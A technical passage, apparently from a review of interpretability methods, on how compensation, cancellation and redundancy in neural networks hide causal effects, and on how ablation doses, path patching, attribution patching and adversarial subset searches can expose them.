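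Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They also discussed a broader hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains. The network would then resemble the stack of error-correcting layers described earlier, and a later layer would compensate for a missing earlier one. The hypothesis fits the backup heads well, but not the heads that apparently receive no compensation.

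### What depends on the explanation

There are two ways to interpret a small ablation effect that results from compensation.

If a downstream component was already opposing the ablated one in the intact network, the compensation is partial cancellation. The small total effect accurately measures how much the output depends on the ablated component once the opposing component has responded. The opposing component also has its own effect in the intact network, which ablating it alone would reveal.

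If the downstream component does nothing until the upstream one is ablated, this is preemption. The small effect of the ablation then understates the upstream component's role in the intact network.

An experiment that compares only the intact network with the ablated one can't show how a downstream component would respond to a smaller change, because both a gradual release and a sudden switch can fit the two measurements.

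### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention to separate these cases. They argue that compensation has a single explanation: the components that seem to compensate were already coupled to the removed signal.

The models judge whether statements are true. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The outcome is the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones. The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model was tested on 478 to 598 pairs, all of which it judged correctly.

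Ahmad and colleagues use "core" to mean the one or two neurons that carry much of a model's verdict. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement cut the margin by 53 to 57 per cent.

Let $m$ be the average of a core neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its value on the partner minus its value on the original. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

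At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it sits halfway between the two statements and no longer distinguishes them. At $\lambda = -1$ it takes its partner's value. Any ablation that sets the neuron to some value $v$ therefore corresponds to a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The same ablation can give very different doses to different pairs. In this invented example, the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4:

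| Value on the true statement | Value on the false partner | Dose from zeroing | Dose from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −9 | −1 |

The doses are for the true statement in each pair. In both pairs, zeroing the neuron pushes it well past the value that means "false" instead of removing its signal. Averaging removes the signal in the first pair and reverses it in the second. In the real data, averaging produced doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. If the experimenter instead copies the value from another statement that is also true, the core's value may barely change, and the experimenter will record a null result because the intervention was so small.

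Uneven doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Nobody has tested this on their data, which is ordinary text without matched pairs.

#### The nested intervention

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how a downstream direction $r$, meaning a neuron or a fixed combination of activations, contributes to the verdict at each dose:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ and run the original statement.
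2. Run the partner statement with the core the same distance from the midpoint on the other side, and record the value of $r$.
3. Rerun the original statement with the core still at dose $\lambda$, but with $r$ set to the recorded value. The resulting fall in the margin is $E_r(\lambda)$.

A positive $E_r$ means that the direction supports the verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. The core has the same value in both runs of the original statement, so its own direct effect drops out of the comparison. They found that, for doses between $-1$ and $1$, the results roughly follow a straight line:

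$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes from information that reaches it by routes other than the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is what it contributes because of the core. The full fit allows different constants for true and false statements. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

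The running network shows what cancellation and preemption look like on this scale. With $A$ as the core, $C$ is a pure counterweight. For preemption, take $D$ as the core and make $E$ the backup described earlier, $E := \max(0, x) - D$. Their contributions to $y$ when $x = +1$ are:

| Dose | 1 (intact) | ½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$, opposing $A$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $E$, backing up $D$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

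$C$ opposes $A$ in the intact network and responds to any change in it. $E$ contributes nothing until $D$ falls past the midpoint.

### Evidence for standing opposition

Of the 81 downstream directions mentioned earlier, the 68 with a reliable slope comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

The most direct evidence that counterweights oppose the verdict in the intact model comes from $\lambda = 1$, where the experimenter has not touched the core. The paper features one counterweight from each model, and their contributions at this setting, summed over a true and a false statement, were −5.7 logits in Qwen, −2.1 in Gemma, −1.5 in Mistral and −0.10 in Llama. A backup like $E$ would have contributed zero. As the core's signal weakened and then reversed, all four counterweights opposed the verdict less, and at large enough doses they supported it.

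The same compensating effects appear in these models before instruction training, so that training did not create them. Nobody in this line of work has made the same comparison with an untrained network.

A direction can have a negative slope without opposing the verdict. If $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the direction contributes 0 in the intact network and 1 when the core's signal is gone. Its response is perfectly linear, yet ablating it alone has no effect, as with an idle backup. Several of Llama's directions are roughly like this, though their contributions are only a few thousandths of a logit. For these directions, the distinction between cancellation and preemption is not very sharp.

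#### Does the straight line rule out a switch?

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at ½ and −½. The median error was 9 per cent of the direction's range. The lines explained between 65 per cent (Mistral) and 91 per cent (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements.

This test is weaker evidence against a switch than it appears. Fitting a line to the backup $E$ at the same three doses gives $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$. The line misses the two new points by about 8 per cent of the range and explains 89 per cent of their variance. A component that switches on abruptly at the midpoint would therefore do about as well as the real directions did. It would also count among the 68 directions that follow the law, because the only requirement is a slope different from zero.

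Ahmad and colleagues provide better evidence by also fitting a curve through the three original points, which cut the misfit at the new doses to about a sixth of the straight line's. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut it to about a quarter. If the responses switched sharply at the midpoint, the segments would fit perfectly and the curve would fit worse than the straight line. The real responses therefore look smooth and slightly bent, though a few precisely measured directions can dominate the total misfit.

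The authors say the new doses test for smoothness, not specifically for linearity. They also say they cannot rule out components that have almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

### The backup heads again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the recipient, using two name movers as the core and 300 pairs of prompts. This is a useful check because other researchers had chosen the task and labelled the heads. Of the ten circuit heads downstream of the core, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

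The strongest of the seven heads was the negative head that McDougall and colleagues had explained. Its slope was −0.89, seven times as large as the next largest. Five of the seven were backup name movers. The other two backup name movers within reach had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

The paper did check these heads for curvature, by dividing the size of the curved term by the slope. A sharp switch at the midpoint would score between about 0.86 and 1. Nine of the ten heads scored below 0.58, which suggests that the backup heads respond gradually to the name movers rather than switching on only when they fail. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's findings if the name movers' output normally suppresses the backup heads, and does so less as it weakens.

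The circuit's other negative head was the exception, as its response fell and then rose. This head depends on the core largely through the strongest counterweight. When Ahmad and colleagues included that counterweight in the core, the curve became almost straight and the head's slope nearly quadrupled, so the counterweight had been masking the head's response.

### Is there one explanation?

The studies seem to disagree about how much normalisation matters. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three counterweights they checked. The results probably differ because Rushing and Nanda deleted heads, which tends to shrink the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped in values from the opposite statement, which need not shrink it. Ahmad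 and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletion.

Compensation in language models therefore has more than one explanation. When removing a component shrinks the normalization divisor, the contributions of other components grow, even if they were never coupled to the one removed. Zeroing a head usually has this effect, and any components that were offsetting the head's output also stop doing so.

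Opposing contributions seem common. Ahmad and colleagues cite a study of 18 models by Oskin, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token were, at the median, seven times as large in total as those supporting it. But opposing contributions compensate for the loss of a component only if they depend on that component. Rushing and Nanda point out that an earlier component might drive both a contribution and its opposite, in which case removing one would leave the other unchanged.

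Three things also limit how far the dose results generalise. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that the weights link to words such as "true", "false" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies to those directions, not to the models as a whole. The four main models performed only one task, which had a one-word answer. All the models are small by current standards.

The law also holds only between a neuron's values on the two statements. Outside that range the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside the range, as replacing one of GPT-2's name movers with its average did for 40 per cent of the pairs.

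Within those limits, the weights are some help in finding counterweights. The alignment between a direction's input weights and the core's output weights predicts the rank order of the slopes' sizes, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. It does not predict the slopes' signs, so an experimenter still has to intervene to tell a counterweight from a relay.

### How close this comes to exact cancellation

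None of these studies found a component with a large direct effect and a total effect of exactly zero across a set of inputs. In Chinchilla, about 30 per cent of the effect remained even at the layers where compensation was strongest. When Gemma's core was reversed, its strongest counterweight restored 17 per cent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 per cent on false ones. The equivalent neuron in Llama made almost no difference.

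Ahmad and colleagues could not have found a core whose effect was exactly cancelled, because they counted a neuron as part of the core only if swapping its value reliably reduced the verdict. $A$ in the running network would have failed that test. Rushing and Nanda selected tokens by direct effect, so their method could have found a component like $A$. Their Pythia-410M head is the closest candidate.

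Near-exact cancellation must be fairly common on single inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation for the same head ranged from far too little to too much, and between those extremes it roughly cancels the effect. An experimenter who tests such a head on one prompt may well get a null result that another prompt would overturn.

Partial compensation can also produce a null result when researchers discard effects below a threshold. If a component contributes 0.05 logits and later components restore 70 per cent of the loss, ablation shows an effect of 0.015 logits. A threshold of 0.02 would exclude this component but keep another that contributes 0.03 without any compensation. Rushing and Nanda argue that this rarely matters for finding circuits, because a few components are so much more important than the rest that they stay above the threshold even after a large reduction. That is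 reasonable when looking for the main parts of a mechanism, but it does not help to show that a particular component plays no part.

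## Interventions that expose cancelled and redundant causes

Ablating $A$, $D$ or $E$ alone does not change the running network's output, though all three have working connections to it. Holding other routes fixed reveals connections hidden by cancellation, and ablating components together reveals those hidden by redundancy.

### Freezing and joint removal

To expose the cancellation, an experimenter sets $A$ to zero and holds $C$ at its original value so that it can't change in response. $y$ then falls by 2 when $x = +1$ and rises by 2 when $x = -1$. Setting $D$ and $E$ to zero together exposes the redundancy. This lowers $y$ by 1 when $x = +1$ and has no effect when $x = -1$, because both were already zero.

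Neither remedy works on the other problem. Zeroing $A$ and $C$ together leaves $y$ unchanged, because their sum is zero before and after the intervention. Freezing $E$ at its original value while zeroing $D$ also leaves $y$ unchanged, because $E$ still supplies the 1.

The same procedure exposes both cancelled and redundant causes. The experimenter first sets the other component to some value, then changes the component of interest and compares the output before and after that change. With $C$ already at zero, zeroing $A$ moves $y$ by 2. With $E$ already at zero, zeroing $D$ lowers $y$ by 1 when $x = +1$. The choice of baseline matters because zeroing $A$ and $C$ together leaves $y$ unchanged relative to the intact network but changes it relative to the network with only $C$ zeroed.

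$F$ is different because its natural values never reach the threshold of 2. Changing $F$ from one natural value to the other has no effect in any of the 16 combinations of the other four components' natural values.

The table lists the results of every kind of test so far. Each pair of numbers gives the change in $y$ when $x = +1$ and the change when $x = -1$. The partner of $A$ is $C$, and the partner of $D$ is $E$.

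| Test | $A$ | $C$ | $D$ | $E$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to $y$ in the wiring | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correlated with $y$ in recordings | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dependent on $y$ given $x$ | no | no | no | no | no |
| Full PC algorithm keeps its edge to $y$ | no | no | no | no | no |
| Zeroed alone | 0, 0 | +2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Patched alone from the other setting of $x$ | 0, 0 | +4, −4 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0, 0 |
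| Zeroed with all others frozen | −2, +2 | +2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Zeroed after its partner is zeroed | −2, +2 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | no partner |
| Set to 5 alone | 0, 0 | +7, +3 | +4, +5 | +4, +5 | +3, +3 |
| Some combination of natural values shows an effect | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Verdict | cancelled by $C$ | active, opposes $A$ | redundant with $E$ | redundant with $D$ | inert on these inputs |

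No single row before the last two is enough to classify every component correctly. Even $C$, which has an obvious effect when zeroed alone, has no effect when $A$ is zero, because $C$ is then already zero.

Freezing also creates states that the network never produces on ordinary inputs, such as $A = 0$ with $C = -2$. The result of freezing therefore shows that $A$ has a working route to $y$, and doesn't contradict the finding that its total effect is zero. The route becomes important if someone later prunes $C$, because $A$ will then change the output by itself.

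### A weaker assumption for experiments

Mazaheri and colleagues turn this procedure into a general method for finding causal graphs. It allows effects to cancel, as long as some effects have no competing route.

A variable $W$ is a most immediate child of $V$ if an arrow leads from $V$ to $W$ and no other directed path connects $V$ to $W$. In the three-variable cancellation, $X_2$ is a most immediate child of $X_1$, but $X_3$ is not, because $X_1$ also affects it through $X_2$.

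Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child, meaning a child it reaches only by the direct edge. If the variables are ordered so that causes come before their effects, the variable's earliest child is one. Any other path to that child would have to go through an even earlier child, and there is none. So cancellation between paths cannot hide all of a variable's effects.

The definition extends to experiments that hold some variables fixed. Holding a variable fixed cuts it off from its causes, so one can delete it from the graph and look for most immediate children in the remaining graph. When an experimenter holds $X_2$ fixed, the direct arrow is the only path left from $X_1$ to $X_3$, so $X_3$ becomes a most immediate child of $X_1$.

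Let $I(S)$ be an intervention on every variable in a set $S$, and let $T$ be a separate set that the experimenter already holds. The conditional change set contains the variables whose distributions change when the experimenter adds $I(S)$:

$$\mathrm{CHG}(I(S) \mid I(T)) = \{V : P_{I(S \cup T)}(V) \neq P_{I(T)}(V)\}$$

Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is the assumption that this set always includes every most immediate child, given $I(T)$, of every variable in $S$. It therefore requires a variable to respond only where a single route remains. Interventional faithfulness requires every descendant to respond, so it fails whenever routes cancel.

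For linear models, Mazaheri and colleagues prove that a version of their assumption with threshold $\lambda$ holds exactly when every coefficient is at least $\lambda$ in absolute value. The condition does not involve sums of products along competing paths. If coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, each arrow violates the condition with probability $\lambda$, so the share of models that violate it is at most $\lambda$ times the number of arrows.

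Take the graph with one source, eight parallel intermediates and one output. Uhler and colleagues' bound put violations of strong faithfulness above 99.9 per cent at $\lambda = 0.01$. The graph has 16 arrows, so the share that violates the new assumption is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15 per cent. (The comparison is rough, because one threshold applies to partial correlations and the other to coefficients.)

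### Two algorithms

The unrestricted algorithm assumes that the experimenter can set any number of variables at once.

1. Intervene on each variable alone and draw an arrow to every other variable that changes.
2. Add an arrow from each variable to everything it can reach along the arrows drawn so far. The result, called the transitive closure, contains every true arrow and usually some false ones.
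3. Go through the variables in causal order. For each candidate arrow from $V$ to $W$, hold all of $W$'s other remaining candidate causes and intervene on $V$. Delete the arrow if $W$ does not change.

In the three-variable cancellation example, setting $X_1$ changes $X_2$ but not $X_3$, setting $X_2$ changes $X_3$, and setting $X_3$ changes neither of the others. The algorithm first draws $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$. Because this graph contains a directed path from $X_1$ to $X_3$, the second step adds the arrow $X_1 \to X_3$, even though setting $X_1$ did not change $X_3$ in the first experiment.

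The third step confirms the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$, since raising $X_1$ by 1 with $X_2$ held raises $X_3$ by 2. Raising $X_2$ by 1 with $X_1$ held lowers $X_3$ by 1, which confirms the arrow from $X_2$ to $X_3$. The arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ is also confirmed, so the algorithm recovers all three. It needs only one experiment besides the three single interventions, because both tests on $X_3$ can use the experiment that sets $X_1$ and $X_2$ together.

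In general, the algorithm needs on the order of $n^2$ interventions for $n$ variables, one for each variable and at most one for each candidate arrow. Some may set as many as $n - 1$ variables at once. The guarantee also requires a graph without loops or unobserved common causes, and interventions that completely cut each variable off from its causes. Adding 1 to $C$ in the example network would not be enough, because $C$ would still respond to $A$ and the cancellation would remain.

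A biologist may be able to knock out only two or three genes at once. The restricted algorithm therefore allows at most $k$ variables per intervention. To test an arrow from $V$ to $W$, it looks for the smallest set of variables that blocks every other path from $V$ to $W$. It runs the test only if that set has fewer than $k$ members, because the intervention must also include $V$.

If $k$ is too small, some false arrows remain. With $k = 1$, the algorithm returns the same graph for the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ as for the triangle with an extra arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$. Telling them apart requires an experiment on two variables, or a test of whether $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent given $X_2$. In the graph with eight parallel intermediates, an experimenter must hold all eight fixed while varying the source to learn that no arrow runs directly from source to output, so $k$ must be at least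 nine. Mazaheri and colleagues call the resulting graph the $k$-robust transitive closure. It keeps an arrow between any two variables that no set of fewer than $k$ other variables can separate.

Someone studying a neural network can set as many activations as they like, so this restriction doesn't apply. The network's wiring already provides a graph that contains every true arrow, so the first two steps are unnecessary. If the only question is which of 1,000 components directly affect the output, the third step needs 1,000 tests.

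### Simulations

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the restricted algorithm on 30 random linear graphs with 10 variables and an expected 25 arrows. They drew 1,000 passive observations and 1,000 more for each intervention. Each intervention replaced a variable with random values centred on $\delta$, where $\delta = 5$ means five standard deviations of the ordinary noise. They scored each recovered graph by its structural Hamming distance, which counts its differences from the true graph.

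They compared it with two methods that use independence tests. One runs the PC algorithm on the passive data and then directs the edges with interventions. The other, IGSP, searches over orderings of the variables, using passive and interventional data together.

| Coefficients | Restricted algorithm | Methods using independence tests |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, $\delta = 10$, no limit on $k$ | about 4 errors | more errors |
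| −0.1 to 0.1, $\delta = 5$ | about 6 errors | about 15 to 19 errors |
| −0.1 to 0.1, $\delta = 10$ | about 4 to 5 errors | about 15 to 19 errors |

With the larger coefficients and $\delta = 1$, all the methods did about equally well. With stronger interventions, the restricted algorithm did better than the others, using $k = 3$ at $\delta = 2$ and $k = 2$ at $\delta \geq 5$.

The paper presents the small coefficients as a way to test cancellation, but they mostly test how well the methods detect weak effects. A route through one intermediate has a strength of at most $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so it can cancel only the weakest direct arrows. A direct arrow has a 60 per cent chance of being weaker than 0.06, roughly the smallest correlation that 1,000 observations can detect. The methods that use independence tests would therefore perform poorly here even if nothing cancelled. Large interventions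 have a real advantage because they make weak arrows detectable, but the restricted algorithm can also request extra experiments, which the other two methods cannot. A fairer test of cancellation would have used large coefficients chosen to offset one another.

### Gates that violate the assumption

The new assumption allows cancellation, but some common functions violate it. Let $Y = X \oplus Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are fair coins. $Y$ is a most immediate child of $X$, since the arrow is the only path from $X$ to $Y$. Yet setting $X$ to 1 leaves $Y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, as before. The same problem occurs with $Z$. The algorithm therefore draws neither arrow in its first step, and it never recovers them because its last step can only delete arrows.

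In a deterministic network, rerunning the same input solves this problem, as it did for single ablations. The assumption then needs to hold only for changes on individual inputs, which it does for XOR.

The choice of test can also create this problem. The published simulations test only for a change in the mean. Zeroing $C$ in the running network spreads out the values of $y$ but leaves their mean at 0.5. A test that compares whole distributions would detect the difference.

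A maximum is harder for the algorithm to handle. Let $Y = \max(P, Q)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are fair coins worth 0 or 1, and suppose the intervention on each variable sets it to 1. Setting either one alone makes $Y$ equal to 1 on every input, so the first step finds both arrows. To test $P$, the algorithm then holds $Q$ at 1. This makes $Y$ equal to 1 whatever the value of $P$, so the algorithm deletes the arrow from $P$. When it tests $Q$, it no longer holds $P$, so it keeps the arrow from $Q$. If it had tested $Q$ first, it would have deleted the arrow from $Q$ and kept the one from $P$. If the interventions had set the variables to 0, it would have kept both arrows.

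Comparing individual inputs does not reveal $P$'s role in the maximum, because $P$ has no effect for any input while $Q$ is at 1. The experimenter needs to hold $Q$ at more than one value. The theory of Mazaheri and colleagues gives each variable a single fixed intervention, which suits a gene knockout better than an activation that can take any value.

With zero as the fixed value, the network in the running example violates the assumption in two ways. Zeroing $D$ or $E$ alone does not change $y$, so the algorithm never draws their arrows to $y$. Holding $A$ at zero also puts $C$ at zero, so zeroing $C$ changes nothing and the algorithm deletes its arrow. In a noisy system, a variable would rarely already have exactly the value the experimenter was about to set.

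### Patching one route at a time

Interpretability researchers hold other routes fixed with path patching, which changes what a component sends along a chosen path and leaves the rest of the network alone. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to name the recipient in a sentence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops it into a general way of stating which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

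*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) explains the advantage of patching a single path over ordinary patching. The paper studies how GPT-2 completes a range of years with an end year later than the start year. If the experimenters patch only the direct path from a late feed-forward layer to the output, any change in the prediction must come from that layer, not from later components. They use activations from prompts whose start year ends in 01. A component that normally favours years after the true start year then favours all years after 01, so the model makes more mistakes.

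*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the procedure in terms of senders, receivers and frozen variables:

1. Run the original input and the alternative input, and record both sets of activations.
2. Rerun the original input with the senders at their alternative values and the frozen variables at their original values. Record the value that each receiver takes.
3. Run the original input once more, changing only the receivers, which take the values just recorded.

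Suppose the original input has $x = +1$ and the alternative has $x = -1$. If $A$ is the sender, $y$ is the receiver and $C$ is frozen, changing $A$ from 2 to −2 lowers $y$ by 4. If $C$ is the receiver instead, $C$ goes from −2 to 2 while $y$ still gets the original value of $A$, so $y$ rises by 4. Ordinary patching of $A$ changes both routes at once, so the two effects sum to zero.

To expose redundancy with path patching, the experimenter has to patch both paths in the same run, which lowers $y$ by 1. Patching only the path from $D$ to $y$ leaves $E$ at 1, and patching only the path from $E$ leaves $D$ at 1, so neither patch alone changes $y$. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with generalising path patching to any number of paths.

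There are too many paths to test them all. In a transformer with 24 attention and feed-forward blocks, a path from the first block to the output at the same position can pass through or skip each of the other 23 blocks. That makes $2^{23}$ paths, or about 8.4 million, not counting paths that visit other positions. Researchers therefore usually start from a hypothesis about which path matters.

### Gradient estimates when effects nearly cancel

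Even patching every component once can be too expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron separately at each position. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $n$ is a component's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output measure, the estimate is

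$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{alternative}} - n_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the original input. In other words, the method assumes that the output changes along a straight line.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined where this estimate misses large effects. One cause is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, the gradient is almost zero, even though a large change could redirect the head completely. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

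The other cause is near-cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the straight-line estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 11 per cent, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 99 per cent below the true total.

GradDrop addresses this cancellation by running one extra backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. Blocking the layer that produces the −9.99 reveals the 10. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so that positive and negative estimates cannot cancel. The full method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the attention remedy.

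In the language model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues patched between a prompt asking for Barcelona's country and another asking for Beijing's. GradDrop recovered three of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. On this one pair of prompts, these two neurons come close to exact cancellation, which researchers have yet to find in a language model. The third had no direct effect, so opposing direct and indirect effects cannot explain why attribution patching missed it.

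GradDrop helped less when averaging over many prompt pairs, because cancellation depended heavily on the particular pair. This fits Rushing and Nanda's finding that compensation for the same head varies widely between tokens.

AtP\* is designed to find components with large total effects, so it can discard cancelled causes. In the running network, the ordinary gradient of $y$ with respect to $A$ is zero. If $C$ has a layer to itself, GradDrop gives $A$ a positive score when it blocks that layer. But Kramár and colleagues then check the highest-scoring components by ordinary patching and discard those with little effect. $A$ would fail this check because its total effect is zero. To find cancelled causes, an experimenter should instead check high GradDrop scores by freezing the later layer.

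### Random subsets

Kramár and colleagues also provide a way to bound the size of a missed effect. They patch random subsets of components, including each component with probability $p$. To estimate a component's effect, they subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. They then test the hypothesis that the component's effect is at least $\theta$. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the effect is smaller than $\theta$. This is better evidence for a null than a failure to detect an effect, which could also result from a small sample.

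The calculation assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. Redundancy and cancellation both break this assumption in detectable ways. Suppose the original input has $x = +1$ and the patches come from $x = -1$. Patching $D$ changes the output only if the subset also contains $E$, which happens with probability $p$, so the average difference for $D$ is $-p$. The average difference for $A$ is $-4p$, because adding $A$ to a subset that contains $C$ undoes the +4 that patching $C$ causes.

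| | $A$ | $C$ | $D$ | $E$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching it alone | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average difference in random subsets, $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ | −2 | +2 | −½ | −½ | 0 |

Kramár and colleagues treat such differences as bias because they want each component's separate effect, but the bias is useful for finding hidden causes. It shrinks quickly as $p$ falls or as the number of interchangeable components grows. With three such components instead of two, the difference for each is $-p^2$, which is only −0.0001 at $p = 0.01$. A larger $p$ gives a stronger signal but disrupts more of the network at once.

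Interactions of this kind occur in trained models. In the three models where two neurons carry much of the true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the neurons separately and together. At low doses, weakening both together changed the downstream directions by more than the sum of the separate effects. They attribute this to each neuron continuing to supply part of the signal while the other is weakened.

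### Adversarial subsets

Removing random subsets of causes shows what usually happens, and searching for the most damaging subset tests whether any combination of removals matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to break the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple parts. The paper divides 24 weight matrices into 38,912 possible parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 parts counted as causally important at any one position in a text.

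A second network assigns each part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input. The researchers then multiply the part by a mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1, so the part stays. If $g = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The output should ideally stay the same for every combination of values of $r$, as in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*.

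This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of two parts that push the output in opposite directions. Removing either one alone changes the output, so their rule counts both as important, even though removing both changes nothing. A circuit faithfulness score would miss this because it measures only the effect of removing parts together.

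Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses two kinds of mask. In a stochastic mask, each $r$ is random. An optimiser produces adversarial masks by repeatedly adjusting $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible.

Adversarial removal can change the output much more than random removal. Suppose 100 unimportant parts contribute to the output, half of them +0.1 each and half −0.1 each, for a total of zero. Removing each part with probability one half typically changes the output by about 0.5. An adversary that removes all 50 negative parts changes it by 5, and random sampling would almost never select exactly those parts.

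The trained decomposition had the same weakness. With stochastic masks, the model's prediction error rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. The effect of adversarial masks depended on how many steps the optimiser took. The measure below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
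| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing only parts labelled unimportant could therefore make the model's predictions much worse. Someone who stopped after 20 steps would have greatly underestimated the damage, and nothing in the results suggests that 320 steps found the worst case.

But Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to an adversary is too strict a requirement. A network may store many more circuits than it uses on a given input, and each idle circuit adds a little noise, which normally averages out. An adversary can change the output by keeping the positive noise and removing the negative noise, as in the example with 100 parts. They don't want to count all those idle circuits as important, so they limit the adversary by making it use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch. It then has to find systematic faults instead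 of tuning $r$ to one text.

They admit they have no fully satisfying account of how much resistance is enough, and suggest considering which removals someone might realistically make. This is sensible for editing a model, but it doesn't settle whether the idle circuits affect the output, and they accept that those circuits are "*somewhat* involved". A researcher who calls a part irrelevant on these grounds should state explicitly that this means its effects are small and unsystematic.

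### The cost of searching combinations

Testing 1,000 components one at a time takes 1,000 runs per input. Testing every pair takes 499,500 runs, and testing every group of three takes 166,167,000. Testing pairs will miss a function that three components can each perform alone. At 1,000 runs per second, testing every pair would take a little over eight minutes per input. At the same rate, testing every pair of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations would take more than 100 million years.

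One shortcut is to patch components in blocks and look inside only the blocks that have an effect. This can miss both cancelled and redundant causes. A block containing both $A$ and $C$ has no effect because they cancel, and $D$ and $E$ have no effect when they are in different blocks because each can substitute for the other. Reshuffling the blocks and trying again helps with both problems.

A greedy search, which drops each component whose removal leaves the output unchanged, needs only about 1,000 runs for 1,000 components, but the result depends on the order in which it tests them. If it tests the example network's components in alphabetical order, it removes $A$, $C$ (already zero without $A$) and $D$, keeps $E$, and removes $F$. If it tests $C$ first, it keeps $C$, then later removes $A$ without retesting $C$, which has become useless. Both searches find smaller networks that reproduce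 the output exactly, but neither shows that the original network also contains a working duplicate of $E$.

Gradient-guided search needs the least computation, but it adds up separate straight-line estimates and so cannot represent an interaction. For example, the component $B$ described earlier has a response that levels off and two inputs of 8. Removing both inputs lowers $B$ by 0.982, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that the estimated fall is only about 0.0001. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes a later method by Hanna and colleagues that improves circuit faithfulness by integrating gradients instead of using the gradient at a single point.

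An adversarial search can find interactions because it recalculates the gradient after each change. If it starts with $D$ and $E$ partly removed, it will reduce whichever is larger until both are gone. But it can stop at a combination that no small change makes worse, and it can only use the interventions it is given. If it can remove $A$ but not $C$, and $C$ can still change in response, no amount of searching will change the output.

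| Search | Cost for 1,000 components on one input | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 499,500 runs | Groups of three or more; effects that need other values |
| Greedy removal | About 1,000 runs | One of two duplicates; components that cancel |
| Gradient-guided | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Interactions; flat regions; near-cancellation, unless it blocks layers |
| Random subsets | As many runs as the experimenter chooses | Rare combinations; large groups of duplicates |
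| Adversarial subsets | At least one forward and one backward pass per step | Combinations the optimiser does not reach or may not try |

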